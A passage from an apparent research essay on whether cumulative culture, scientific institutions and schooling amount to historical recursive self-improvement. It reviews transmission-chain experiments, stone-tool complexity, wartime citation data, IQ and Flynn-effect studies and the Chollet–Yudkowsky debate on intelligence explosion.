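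In 14 chains of five students, the wheel's average speed on the last try rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth, where the maximum possible was about 154. The students also had to predict which of two wheels would be faster, and their average score on this test did not improve, at 4.6 out of 10 for the first student in a chain and 4.5 for the last. Students in 14 more chains could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Those who received a theory about one of the two factors that affected a wheel's speed understood that factor better and the other worse, because they tried fewer kinds of wheel.

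Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the work with 90 people in Gothenburg. Wheel speeds rose again, and the written theories improved over the first four generations. Better theories went with faster wheels. Scores on the prediction test were unrelated to wheel speed or theory quality. The researchers argue that the test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels, not comparing them. They also report that a team in Lyon, using a similar wheel, found that people's technical reasoning did matter.

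The three experiments show that a tool can improve before anyone can explain it. They do not show that understanding stays behind, since the result depends on how researchers measure understanding. The useful test for improving the improver would be whether someone at the end of a chain does better on an unfamiliar machine, but the Lille and Gothenburg tests covered only the same wheel.

Understanding a procedure becomes valuable when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* discusses Henrich's example of manioc, a root that people in the Amazon make safe to eat through a long series of steps whose purpose they often cannot explain. Copying the steps works as long as conditions stay the same. If people move to a place with different plants or materials, knowing the reason for each step lets them adapt the procedure. Without that knowledge,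 they may drop a step that matters.

### Copying a better way to think

People can also copy ways of thinking. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, asked 3,450 people to find the hidden order of six images by comparing two at a time. If a pair was out of order, the images swapped places. People earned more for using fewer comparisons, and many rediscovered procedures that computer scientists already use.

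The two most common algorithms differed in difficulty. In selection sort, the player works through a fixed list of 15 comparisons, which always succeeds. In gnome sort, the player compares neighbouring images, follows each one back until it stops swapping, and then returns to where that sweep began. Gnome sort can take as few as five comparisons, but it is harder to describe and learn because each move depends on the result of the last.

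The experiment had 20 populations of 12 generations each. In half of them, learners could see the previous generation's scores and choose whom to watch. Learners in the other half had no scores to go by. People who worked alone averaged 0.33 on a scale where 1 is the theoretical best. Over the last four generations, the average was 0.43 without visible scores and 0.51 with them. Selection sort dominated nine of the ten populations without scores, while gnome sort dominated eight of the ten with them.

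A simple calculation suggests why the choice of teacher mattered so much. In the populations with visible scores, about 35% of people who learned from a high performer became high performers. If each learner had one teacher, a method passed on 35% of the time would survive only if each user had nearly three pupils on average. When learners choose teachers at random, each person has only one pupil on average. A method that is hard to learn can still spread if many learners choose the best performers.

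People who practised alone, for as many trials as four generations would get, scored better than the populations without visible scores but worse than those with them. So a better procedure for thinking built up in a population and then improved the performance of people who would probably not have found it themselves. The procedure was for one kind of puzzle, though, and the experiment did not test whether learning gnome sort helped anyone invent the next method.

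### Toolkits and stone tools

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence on group size comes from Pacific islands. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing tools of ten island societies at about the time of early European contact. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Across all ten, societies with ten times the population had, on average, a little under twice as many kinds of tool. Larger populations also had more complicated tools.

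Ten societies make a small sample, and Hawaii is far larger than the rest. Tonga, with 17,500 people, had 55 kinds of tool, while Manus, with 13,000, had 28. In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three archaeologists argued that population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity. They criticised the assumption that everyone can find and copy the most skilled person, and pointed to studies of hunter-gatherers in which toolkits varied with climate and the risk of going hungry, not with population. They also disputed Henrich's reading of the Tasmanian evidence. Kline, Boyd, Henrich and others replied that the theory concerns the number of people in contact, not the census population of one society.

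That reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because nobody recorded who learned from whom on prehistoric coasts. A safer claim is that group size can limit what a society knows, and that whether people make a tool often depends on whether they need it.

Stone tools give a longer record. In a 2024 study, Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps in 62 ways of making them, from sites covering the last 3.3 million years. They estimated that an individual could manage one to six steps without accumulated knowledge, based on the tools of other primates and experiments in which untrained people chipped stone. Tools older than 1.8 million years took two to four steps. Those made between then and 600,000 years ago took four to seven, so most were still within an individual's reach. After that, some took as many as eighteen.

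Paige and Perreault concluded that human ancestors probably depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. This is a minimum age, because wooden tools, clothing and knowledge about plants rarely survive, and a short procedure can still be too hard for one person to discover. Even this date is well before modern humans appeared and more than half a million years before farming.

### Whether culture changes minds or only fills them

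Yudkowsky would answer that culture improved metaknowledge and left the brain's own workings alone. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes gives culture a larger role. She compares what people think about to grain, and the mental processes they think with to mills. Most writers agree that culture supplies the grain. Heyes argues that it also builds the mills, including imitation, language, the ability to work out what others are thinking, and deliberate strategies for choosing whom to learn from. In her view genes supply only a starting point, mainly more tolerance of other people, more attention to faces and voices, and a stronger version of the general learning that other animals have.

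If Heyes is right, cumulative culture produced some of the abilities people use to transmit it. People who imitate better pass on every skill more accurately, including the games and habits through which children learn to imitate. Culture would then have lowered *m* in Henrich's equation, and this feedback would be a slow form of recursive self-improvement.

Newborns are an important test, since a baby who imitates within days of birth cannot have learned to do so from others. Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported such imitation in 1977. Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 babies over their first nine weeks and reported in 2016 that the babies were no more likely to make a gesture after seeing it than after seeing a different one. Meltzoff and others criticise how the team ran and analysed the tests.

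For language, the evidence favours Heyes's critics more. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children around 1980, the pupils had no common sign language. They created one, and younger children made its grammar more regular than what they had seen from older signers. Children evidently bring a good deal to language, but researchers still dispute whether this is a special capacity or general learning applied to communication. As for reading other people's minds, some experiments suggest that infants in their second year can follow a person's false belief, but other laboratories have had trouble repeating several of these experiments.

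Reading is a cleaner case, because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for natural selection to have built a brain region for it. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal in 2010, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In readers, an area on the underside of the left hemisphere responded strongly to written words, visual areas responded more sharply to printed text, and a region that processes speech sounds responded more strongly to spoken language. Most of these changes also appeared in people who had learned as adults. The same left-hemisphere area responded slightly less to faces in readers, which suggested that reading had taken over some of its space. A later study of about ninety adults in India, by Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues, found no such reduction.

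Learning to juggle also changes the brain, so a changed brain scan does not by itself show that someone thinks better. The clearest gain from learning an alphabet is fairly narrow. In 1979 José Morais and colleagues found that Portuguese adults who had never learned to read had great difficulty removing the first sound from a spoken word, while similar adults who had learned late could do it. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole looked for wider effects among the Vai of Liberia, many of whom learn a local script outside school. Those who could read the script did better on tasks similar to what they used it for, such as explaining the rules of a board game in a letter-like form. They showed no general advantage in reasoning, whereas people who had attended school did better at explaining their answers.

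Reading may matter more for what it gives access to than for how it changes the brain. A reader doesn't need a better brain to learn from people who are far away or dead, which enlarges *N*, or to check a copy against the original, which lowers *m*.

Number words similarly help memory. The Pirahã, a people of the Brazilian Amazon, have no words for exact numbers. Peter Gordon reported in 2004 that they made many errors when matching groups of more than about three objects. Michael Frank and colleagues tested 14 Pirahã adults in 2008 and found that they could match rows of up to ten objects when both rows were visible, but made errors when they had to remember the number or convert it into a different arrangement. Frank's team concluded that people can grasp exact equality without number words, and that the words are a "cognitive technology" for keeping track of exact quantities over time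 and in different settings.

Brian Butterworth and colleagues went further that year, concluding that the ability to think about exact numbers is innate. They tested children aged four to seven in two Australian communities whose languages have few number words. These children remembered and added small collections as well as English-speaking children in Melbourne did. The tests used small numbers, however, and people who must handle hundreds of objects still need a counting system. Both sides can accept that children are born with some sense of quantity and that counting extends it to tasks they could not otherwise do.

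These findings blur Yudkowsky's boundary between the cognitive level and metaknowledge, because counting is both something people know and something their minds do whenever they handle a quantity. His clarification that a constant brain means constant rules for learning holds up, since none of these studies shows that literacy or counting changed the rules by which brain cells adjust to experience. But the ability to do research depends on the mind that learning produces as well as on those rules.

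His example of the chimpanzee that cannot become a scientist has a similar gap. It shows that a human brain is necessary, but culture is necessary too, since a person raised without number words cannot keep exact accounts. If the effects of brain and culture multiply each other, the chimpanzee's failure does not show how far culture can raise the ability of someone with a human brain.

Hanson's view of intelligence fits the evidence on reading and counting rather well. According to AI Impacts, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general, and that it improves through many small innovations. An alphabet and a counting system are tools of this kind, since each made a specific set of tasks possible without producing a general leap in reasoning.

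### Many rounds and little growth

Cumulative culture improved people's skills, some of their procedures for thinking and the connections through which they learned from one another. If Heyes is right, it also improved their ability to learn from others. Mostly, nobody directed these improvements. People tried to catch more fish or to imitate a respected neighbour, and better techniques spread because others copied them. Parents also taught and craftsmen experimented deliberately, but few of them were trying to improve learning itself.

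The improved learners could repeat the step, which the products of natural selection could not. A full round took about a generation, because children had to grow up before they could teach. Adults also copied one another, so a single technique could spread within a season. By Paige and Perreault's date, about 24,000 generations have passed since toolmaking went beyond what one person could invent.

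Growth hardly sped up for most of that time. At the pace of Hanson's foraging mode, output would have grown only about sixfold between 600,000 years ago and the start of farming. If culture was making people better at improving culture, the effect must have been very weak, or populations must have kept losing what they gained. Small, scattered groups would often have fallen below the threshold in Henrich's equation. Hanson's early figures are too sparse to show which explanation is right.

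## Scientific institutions

A scientific institution is a lasting organisation or set of rules that shapes how researchers work. The people who founded scientific societies, journals and research universities set out to improve learning itself, which early toolmakers rarely did, though both groups had the same kind of brain.

### How an institution raises output

Seventeenth-century scientists often kept their discoveries secret. The English scientist Robert Hooke first published his law of springs as a scrambled row of letters, which let him claim the discovery without revealing it. Scientific journals, which began in 1665, gave credit to whoever published first, so a scientist who wanted recognition had to share the result.

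Open publication lets researchers build on others' findings and avoid repeating finished work. In the idea production function, this acts partly like a rise in researcher quality (*q*) and partly like a rise in the duplication exponent (*λ*). But credit for being first leads rival teams to race for the same discovery, which lowers *λ*.

Publication also makes specialisation possible. Suppose a problem requires ten skills, each of which takes a year to learn. In a 30-year career, someone who learns all ten has 20 years left for research, while someone who learns one has 29. Ten specialists therefore have 45% more research time than ten generalists, but they can combine their skills only if they can find and understand one another's work. Hanson's networks of specialists depend on this access.

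The research university, which took shape in nineteenth-century Germany, trained students by having them work on unsolved problems beside experienced scientists. Industrial laboratories, which German dye makers helped pioneer, brought salaried specialists and expensive equipment together.

These mechanisms are plausible, but good institutions also attract able people, so comparing them with weaker ones overstates their effect. Economists have therefore looked for events that changed an institution while the scientists or their discoveries stayed the same.

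### Shared materials

To extend an experiment on tumour cells, a laboratory needs the same cells and must be sure they are correctly labelled. Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that HeLa, a vigorous line of cancer cells, had contaminated dozens of lines in wide use in the 1970s, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. All biologists benefit when someone checks and stores such materials, but no individual gains much by doing it for the rest. Biological resource centres do this work and supply the materials to other laboratories.

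Furman and Stern (2011), in *Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants*, measured how much the American Type Culture Collection, a repository of biological materials, added to later research. Important materials are more likely to end up in a good collection, so to isolate the collection's effect they studied three specialised collections that moved there for reasons unrelated to the materials' importance. Two moved in the early 1980s because the institutes that held them had funding problems, and the third began to move in 1994, when its keeper changed jobs.

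The centre links each material to a published article about it. The economists counted citations to 108 such articles before and after the move, and compared them with 108 similar articles from the same journals. In the manuscript of the paper, Furman and Stern (2010) report these estimates, among others:

| Comparison | Rise in yearly citations after the move |
|---|---|
| Articles in the moved collections against their paired articles | More than 70% |
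| Each article against its own earlier record | 125% |
| The same, allowing the moved articles a different trend with age | 68% |

The rise in citations ranges from 57% to 135% across the calculations. It was about 40% just after the move and more than 125% ten years later. The number of institutions citing an article for the first time rose by 98%. Citations from papers that spanned several fields more than doubled, while those from single-field papers fell slightly. Researchers on complex projects probably gain most from materials they can trust.

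Citations measure use, but a laboratory that takes up one cell line may drop another project. Furman and Stern checked for one kind of switching and found that related articles by the same scientists also gained citations. They did not measure the work that other scientists might have done instead, so science as a whole may have gained less than these figures suggest.

They also roughly compared costs. Depositing a material cost at most about $10,000, while ordinary research funding cost about $2,900 per citation. On these figures, a citation gained through a deposit cost between a third and less than a tenth as much.

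### Scientists cut off by war

The First World War provides the opposite kind of evidence, because it broke an institution that had worked well. By 1914 scientists published in international journals and met at international conferences. The war split them into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany, whose scientists had won more than 40% of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Journals arrived late or not at all, and after the war Allied scientists boycotted their Central colleagues.

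*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) combined censuses of the world's university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After the First World War began, the share of citations that went to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall similarly, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the newer work rather than unwilling to cite it.

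The economists then compared scientists in fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy camp with those in fields that had relied on leading research from home. American biochemists had depended heavily on Germany, and 32% of their citations to leading research went to the enemy camp. After 1914 their output of papers fell by about 30% relative to American biologists' output. Scientists dependent on the enemy camp also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

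War disrupts science in other ways, so Iaria and colleagues controlled for changes that affected whole fields or camps. Their results also held when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons. They checked obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers.

Above-median scientists lost 5 to 15 times as much output as the others in absolute terms. Iaria and colleagues take this as a sign that access to the best research and a scientist's own ability reinforce each other. Part of the gap, however, exists because productive scientists had more output to lose.

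These findings expose a weakness in the idea production function, where existing technology enters as A^(1−β), or A^(−2) when β is 3. Taken literally, losing access to a third of existing knowledge would more than double the speed of progress. Past discoveries give researchers something to build on but also leave fewer easy ideas to find, and the exponent combines both effects. The war took away much of what scientists could build on without bringing back the easy ideas. Better communication can therefore raise output even when ideas are getting harder to find.

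### Freedom to fail and access to useful knowledge

Funding rules affect what scientists attempt. In 2011 the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared American biomedical researchers funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who had won early-career prizes and relied on government grants. Howard Hughes chooses people rather than projects, tolerates early failure and lets its scientists change direction. The National Institutes of Health, the main government funder, typically reviews specific projects over shorter periods.

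The Howard Hughes investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than scientists with similar past achievements, and they moved into newer lines of research. They also published more papers that attracted little notice. The funder picks scientists it expects to do well and supports them generously, so matching on past achievement cannot fully isolate the effect of its rules.

If the rules do explain part of the difference, they do so by encouraging variety, which matters when only the best idea counts. Suppose researchers draw 100 ideas whose quality follows a bell curve, and a new funding rule widens the spread by a quarter without changing the average. The median quality of the best idea rises from 2.46 to about 3.08 standard deviations above the average, measured by the old spread. Under the old rule, researchers would have needed more than six times as many ideas to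 do as well.

Research also has to reach people who can use it. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer (2015) used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, a reference work of the French Enlightenment, to estimate how many people in each city were interested in science and technology. Cities with more subscribers per person grew faster once French industry began to expand, and their firms were more productive in innovative industries. Ordinary literacy was higher in more developed cities but did not predict their growth. The subscriptions show where interested readers lived, so the study is evidence about a local elite more than about the effect of the books. Something else about these cities may also have attracted both readers and industry.

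### Chollet's argument that civilisation already improves itself

The AI researcher François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, drew a lesson about AI from this kind of history. His 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, argues in outline that:

1. Intelligence is always adapted to a particular body, environment and set of problems, so nobody can increase it without limit by improving the brain alone.
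2. People solve problems mainly with external tools, such as books, mathematics and computers, and the brain is not what holds them back.
3. Civilisation uses these tools to make better ones, so recursive self-improvement has been under way for a long time.
4. It has produced only linear progress, because bottlenecks, communication costs and longer training absorb the gains.
5. AI systems will join this process without changing its character.

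Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet supports step 1 with a theorem that no method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world has patterns, so some methods are more general than others. For example, a rule that always gives heads a 73% chance works well only for a coin with about that bias. Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, soon does nearly as well on that coin and adapts to any other. This answers Chollet's argument from the theorem, but it leaves open how much experience an AI would need to master a new field.

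Yudkowsky disputes step 2 by imagining AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers stay the same. He guesses that progress might speed up only 50-fold, which would still show that brains had been a bottleneck. If thinking and waiting for experiments simply alternate, a 50-fold gain means that thinking took up 98% of the time before the speed-up. If experiments had taken up a fifth of the time, progress could speed up only fivefold. Researchers could adapt by running smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expects, but neither he nor Chollet had measured how researchers' time divides between thinking and experiments.

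The wartime evidence supports Chollet's claim that ability depends heavily on what lies outside the brain, but better brains could still add a lot. If access and ability reinforce each other, as Iaria and colleagues think, better tools make better brains more valuable.

Yudkowsky disputes step 4 by pointing out that world output has grown exponentially. This refutes Chollet's general claim that no complex system grows this way, but it does not show that science speeds itself up, because the number of people and researchers also grew. He broadly agrees that recent progress in physics, mathematics and medicine has been linear, which he blames on human bureaucracies.

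Part of the disagreement may be about units. Chollet judges that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. If each doubling of ability counts as one unit of progress, exponential growth looks linear. On an ordinary scale, steps 3 and 4 are hard to combine. In the equation dy/dt = y^a, linear progress means that *a* is zero, so earlier discoveries do not speed up later ones. Better tools could still help, but only if growing difficulty cancelled their benefit almost exactly. Chollet's argument would then depend on the kind of coincidence that Yudkowsky had compared to flying through a keyhole.

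Yudkowsky also objects to the move from step 3 to step 5. He argues that a nuclear explosion and a growing investment are both feedback loops but run at very different speeds. He is right that a long history of slow self-improvement cannot rule out a fast version, but his argument does not show that AI's self-improvement would be fast.

His main evidence for speed is AlphaGo Zero, a program that in three days of playing against itself surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go. The rules of Go let a program check the result of every game instantly and without error. Biologists working with contaminated cells had no such check, and some were wrong for years. Mathematics and programming are closer to Go in this respect.

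Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. He takes this to show that human brains combine inefficiently. But the players chose their moves by popular vote, a crude way of organising experts, so the game also shows how much a group's performance depends on its institutions.

Chollet's conclusion requires that AI research stay limited by things that more or better minds cannot relieve. Yudkowsky's requires that the limits come mostly from human brains and slow communication between them. The studies of institutions give each conclusion some support. Copies of one AI system could share a new result immediately, which would remove the kind of delay that hurt American biochemists, but the copies would still have to wait for cells to grow.

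### Hall's scientific community

The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall treated science as a self-improving system ten years before Chollet. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), he asked whether any learning system could improve itself without limit. Programs such as EURISKO had all stalled. Individual people do not show runaway improvement either, because their memories are slow, they grow old, and they can become so set in their ways that they miss better ideas.

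Hall argues that the scientific community escapes these limits because its members get stuck in different places, so someone eventually finds the approach that works. He writes that science and technology have "exhibited a positive feedback self-improvement along an exponential trend line". He reasons that if engineers can build a machine as capable as a person, they can build a community of such machines that improves itself as science does.

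He therefore expected takeoff to require many AI systems at the level of research scientists, and so to be slower than others had imagined. He also predicted that early human-level AIs would do the work of secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That prediction now looks wrong, since AI systems learned to program early.

Hall gives no measurements for his exponential trend, and even if learning has no limit, it need not speed up, because each discovery could take longer than the last. His argument about variety is stronger, and it counts against a community of copies of one AI system.

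### Deliberate improvement in slow rounds

Scientific institutions improved the organisation and tools of research and, through training, the skills of researchers. People who did or paid for research made many of these improvements deliberately, and could make more. World growth was much faster in the centuries when these institutions spread than in the farming era. But population, schooling and the number of researchers were also rising, so the timing alone cannot show how much the institutions contributed.

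Even regular reforms would not necessarily make growth accelerate. If a new reform raised researchers' output by 30% every 25 years, quality would grow by about 1% a year. With λ = 1 and β = 3, that would add about a third of a percentage point to the yearly growth of technology. The gain over a century would be large, but the addition to the growth rate would stay the same size. Acceleration would require larger or more frequent reforms, and several things worked against that.

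Many reforms can happen only once. For example, a journal that everyone can already read cannot be made more open. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, the economist Phil Trammell suggested that patents and a culture of enterprise had a similar one-time effect, by giving people a reason to pursue inventions they could have made earlier. The resulting burst of growth may later fade, and economists who overlook this may mistake the slowdown for ideas becoming harder to find.

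Learning which reforms work also takes a long time. Universities need years to train a student and decades to judge a new training method. The American Type Culture Collection opened in 1925, and Furman and Stern measured its effect on research about eighty years later. By contrast, a programmer can often test a change to software the same day.

Few people had much reason to look for such reforms, because most of the benefit goes to others. If Furman and Stern's cost estimates are roughly right, funders had been overlooking a cheap way to make research more productive, so some of the slowness came from neglect. Better institutions may still be possible.

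Discoveries also rarely improved the institutions that produced them. A new result in chemistry does not usually help anyone run a university or referee a paper, so the feedback strength (*θ*) was probably low. Computers and the internet are exceptions, since they came partly from research and changed how researchers work. Gains could also be lost. Iaria and colleagues used the similarity between paper titles from the two wartime camps as a sign of shared research interests, and it did not return to its pre-war level until 1930.

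Slow communication between researchers also held back progress. Trammell and Korinek expect larger AI systems to ease this problem. Trammell told Epoch AI that writing and the internet had helped, but that even an unlimited number of engineers could improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes.

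## Schooling and the rise in test scores

Scientific institutions mostly help people who have already chosen research, whereas mass schooling reaches almost everyone before they choose an occupation. It is the clearest case of people deliberately raising the abilities of later generations. Governments made school compulsory for several reasons, including religion, national unity and the need for literate workers. Few were thinking about future discoveries, but they did intend children to learn to do things their parents could not.

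This case also has a rough measure of ability. Psychologists have given IQ tests to millions of pupils and military recruits since the early twentieth century. They set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

### What a year of school adds

People who stay at school longer score higher on IQ tests, partly because able pupils tend to stay longer. To separate the two effects, the psychologists Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 28 studies that covered 615,812 people and used one of three designs:

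| Design | People | Average age at the final test | IQ points per extra year of education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the same people before and after they receive different amounts of education | 51,645 | 63 | 1.2 |
| Compare people affected by a change in school-leaving law with people who were not | 456,963 | 48 | 2.1 |
| Compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 107,204 | 10 | 5.2 |

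Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and its municipalities made the change at different times. Christian Brinch and Taryn Galloway compared the conscription test scores of young men from places that had and had not yet changed. They estimated that each added year of schooling raised IQ by 3.7 points.

The cut-off design relies on the fact that two children born a few days apart can differ by a whole year of schooling. It gives the largest effect, but it is the weakest evidence about adult ability. The children were about ten years old, and no study that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found had checked whether the gain lasted until adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of school subjects (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8 points).

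The adult estimates have weaknesses too. Studies that test people twice compare those who had the same early score but went on to different amounts of education. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* questions whether this design shows any real gain from higher education, because early scores are imperfect measures of ability. Suppose future university students average 110 at age 13, everyone else averages 95, and a fifth of the variation within each group is luck on the day. If one pupil from each group scored 105, the future student probably had a slightly bad day and the other a good one, so their real levels are probably nearer 106 and 103. A later test would show this three-point gap even if university had no effect, and researchers would credit each of four years at university with 0.75 points, more than half of the 1.2 points in the table.

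Changes in the law avoid this problem, since pupils did not choose when their municipality adopted them. But they mostly affect people who would otherwise have left as early as possible, so the result may not apply to a tenth or fifteenth year of education. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* instead compared people with different genetic variants linked to longer schooling, and estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, per year of schooling. Variants that also affect ability directly could inflate that figure.

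The effect of schooling therefore looks real, and one or two points a year is a reasonable estimate for adults. Whether the gain lasts is less certain. In the studies that tested people twice, the gain per year of education fell from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83, but the studies of school laws showed no such decline. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob also knew of no rigorous study of whether the gains keep adding up with more years of education.

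### A century of rising scores

Schooling spread while test scores rose in much of the world, a rise that psychologists call the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples of almost four million people in 31 countries. They found an average gain of 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013, or about 29 points in all. The pace varied a good deal:

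| Period | Gain per decade, in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Early twentieth century | 0.8 |
| 1920s to 1935 | 7.2 |
| 1935 to 1947 | 2.1 |
| 1947 to 1976 | 3.0 |
| After 1976 | 2.3 |

American adults gained about one year of schooling per decade in the second half of the century. If each year adds 1.2 to 2.1 points and the gains add up, schooling would explain between two-fifths and three-quarters of a rise of 2.8 points per decade.

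Pietschnig and Voracek agree that education contributed but doubt it was the only cause. Infants too young for school also scored higher, as did people in rural Kenya, whose scores rose by about 25 points between 1984 and 1998. Better nutrition, less disease and less exposure to lead may all have helped, and people may have become more willing to guess on multiple-choice tests.

### The fall among Norwegian brothers

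In several countries the rise has stopped or reversed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012.

Norway has the most informative data, because nearly all its young men took a test before military service. According to the magazine Reason, the average rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989. The World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018) gives a larger fall of five points between the 1975 and 1991 cohorts. Missing scores may explain part of the difference. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019) explain in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling* that a growing number of men had no score and that these men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the recorded averages hid part of the decline.

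Some researchers had blamed the fall on genes, arguing that parents of lower ability were having more children. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg tested this in *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018) by comparing full brothers. If the genetic explanation were right, scores would fall as the mix of families changed, but not between brothers, because a younger brother does not on average inherit worse genes than an older one. After allowing for birth order and missing scores, they found the whole rise and the whole fall among brothers. Something in the environment had therefore changed within the few years that separate brothers, though the economists could not say what.

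Scores fell in Norway despite a rich economy, long schooling and a stable gene pool, so these conditions do not guarantee that minds will steadily improve. Gains that depend on the environment can be lost when it changes, whereas a programmer can keep the old version of a piece of software and return to it if the new one is worse.

### General ability or particular skills

Psychologists distinguish *g*, or general ability, from the skills that particular tests require. They infer *g* from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Each test reflects *g* to a different degree, which psychologists call its loading. A gain on any one test can therefore have two sources:

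gain on a test = loading × gain in g + gain in the skill specific to that test

If *g* rose by ten points and nothing else changed, scores would rise by eight points on a test with a loading of 0.8 and by five on a test with a loading of 0.5. The largest gains would appear on the tests most strongly correlated with *g*.

Pietschnig and Voracek found the reverse. Scores rose by 4.1 points a decade on tests of fluid ability (reasoning with little prior knowledge, such as continuing a series of numbers), but by only 2.1 points on tests of crystallised ability, such as vocabulary and general knowledge. Pietschnig and Voracek consider crystallised tests more closely tied to *g*, so they conclude that the gains were not in general ability. That view is disputable, since many psychologists have regarded abstract puzzles as among the best measures of *g*. Earlier studies of the question also disagree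 with one another.

The same doubt applies to schooling, because most of the studies that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined used single tests and could not show whether *g* had risen. Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary had already studied this question in 2015, in Scots who took a test as children and a range of tests in old age. Longer education was associated with better results on particular tests, but not through higher *g*. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* suggests ways school might still improve reasoning, such as by giving people better strategies or by making greater demands on memory and reasoning than a job would.

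By modern norms, people a century ago would have had an average IQ of around 70, a score that psychologists now associate with intellectual disability, yet they ran farms, businesses and governments. Flynn did not think they were dull. He argued that modern people had learned to sort the world into abstract categories. Asked what dogs and rabbits have in common, someone in 1900 might have said that people use dogs to hunt rabbits, whereas the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals.

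Changes in tests and habits can also move scores without any change in ability. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* reports that Norwegian scores in arithmetic and vocabulary fell sharply from the mid-1990s, and that one group of researchers blamed digital calculation tools and outdated words in the vocabulary test. Outdated words can lower scores even when useful ability has not declined.

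The gains still have value for research, because a scientist needs to classify things abstractly and reason about imaginary cases, whether or not these habits belong to *g*. They are learned tools for thinking, like the counting words that help people keep track of quantities. But the evidence on *g* makes it unlikely that the average person of 2013 was as far ahead of the average person of 1909 as someone today who scores 129 is ahead of someone who scores 100.

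The distribution of the gains also matters, because many discoveries come from a small number of unusually able people. If all scores had risen by 30 points, the share of people scoring above 145 would have grown from about one in 740 to one in six. No one thinks that great scientists became over a hundred times more common. In Denmark, according to the Nordic review, the gains between the 1950s and the 1980s were largest among low scorers. Schooling that mostly helps weaker pupils can raise a population's average a lot while doing little for the people who go on to do research.

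### Education's share of American growth

Growth accounting is a method that economists use to divide economic growth among its causes. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, start from the equation

Y = K^α (A·h·N)^(1−α)

where *Y* is output, *K* is physical capital such as machines and buildings, *A* is the stock of ideas, *h* is human capital per person and *N* is hours worked. American output per hour grew by about 2% a year from 1950 to 2007, and they divide it as follows:

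| Source | Percentage points per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human capital, mainly education | 0.4 | 20% |
| A larger share of workers in research | 1.2 | 58% |
| Growing population | 0.4 | 21% |

Fernald and Jones base their estimate for education on wages. American adults gained about a year of schooling per decade, and workers with an extra year earn about 6% more. If the higher pay reflects higher output, rising education adds about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. Fernald and Jones get 0.4 because they use a broader index of workers' quality that grows a little more slowly. In the conference version of *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, they explain that Jones's 2002 calculation used educational attainment alone. With attainment alone, the rough wage calculation would put education's share nearer 30% of growth. Jones put education and research intensity together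 at 80%.

Estimates of schooling's contribution based on wages could be too high or too low. Employers may pay graduates more partly because a degree identifies people who were already able and diligent, in which case the method overstates the effect of schooling. But the method also leaves out any improvement in researchers. Fernald and Jones count researchers without adjusting for their education, and their count grew by 4.2% a year. If each researcher had also become 0.6% better every year, an eighth of the growth in research effort would have come from quality. About 0.2 of the 1.6 percentage points that they attribute to more researchers and a larger population would then be due to education.

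### Steady growth, two readings

The share of American adults who had finished high school rose from less than a quarter in 1940 to more than 80% in 1993. This large rise in education came with little or no lasting acceleration in the growth of income per person, which has been close to 2% a year since 1870. Growth averaged 1.76% a year before 1929 and 2.23% from then until 2007, and changes in measurement account for part of that difference.

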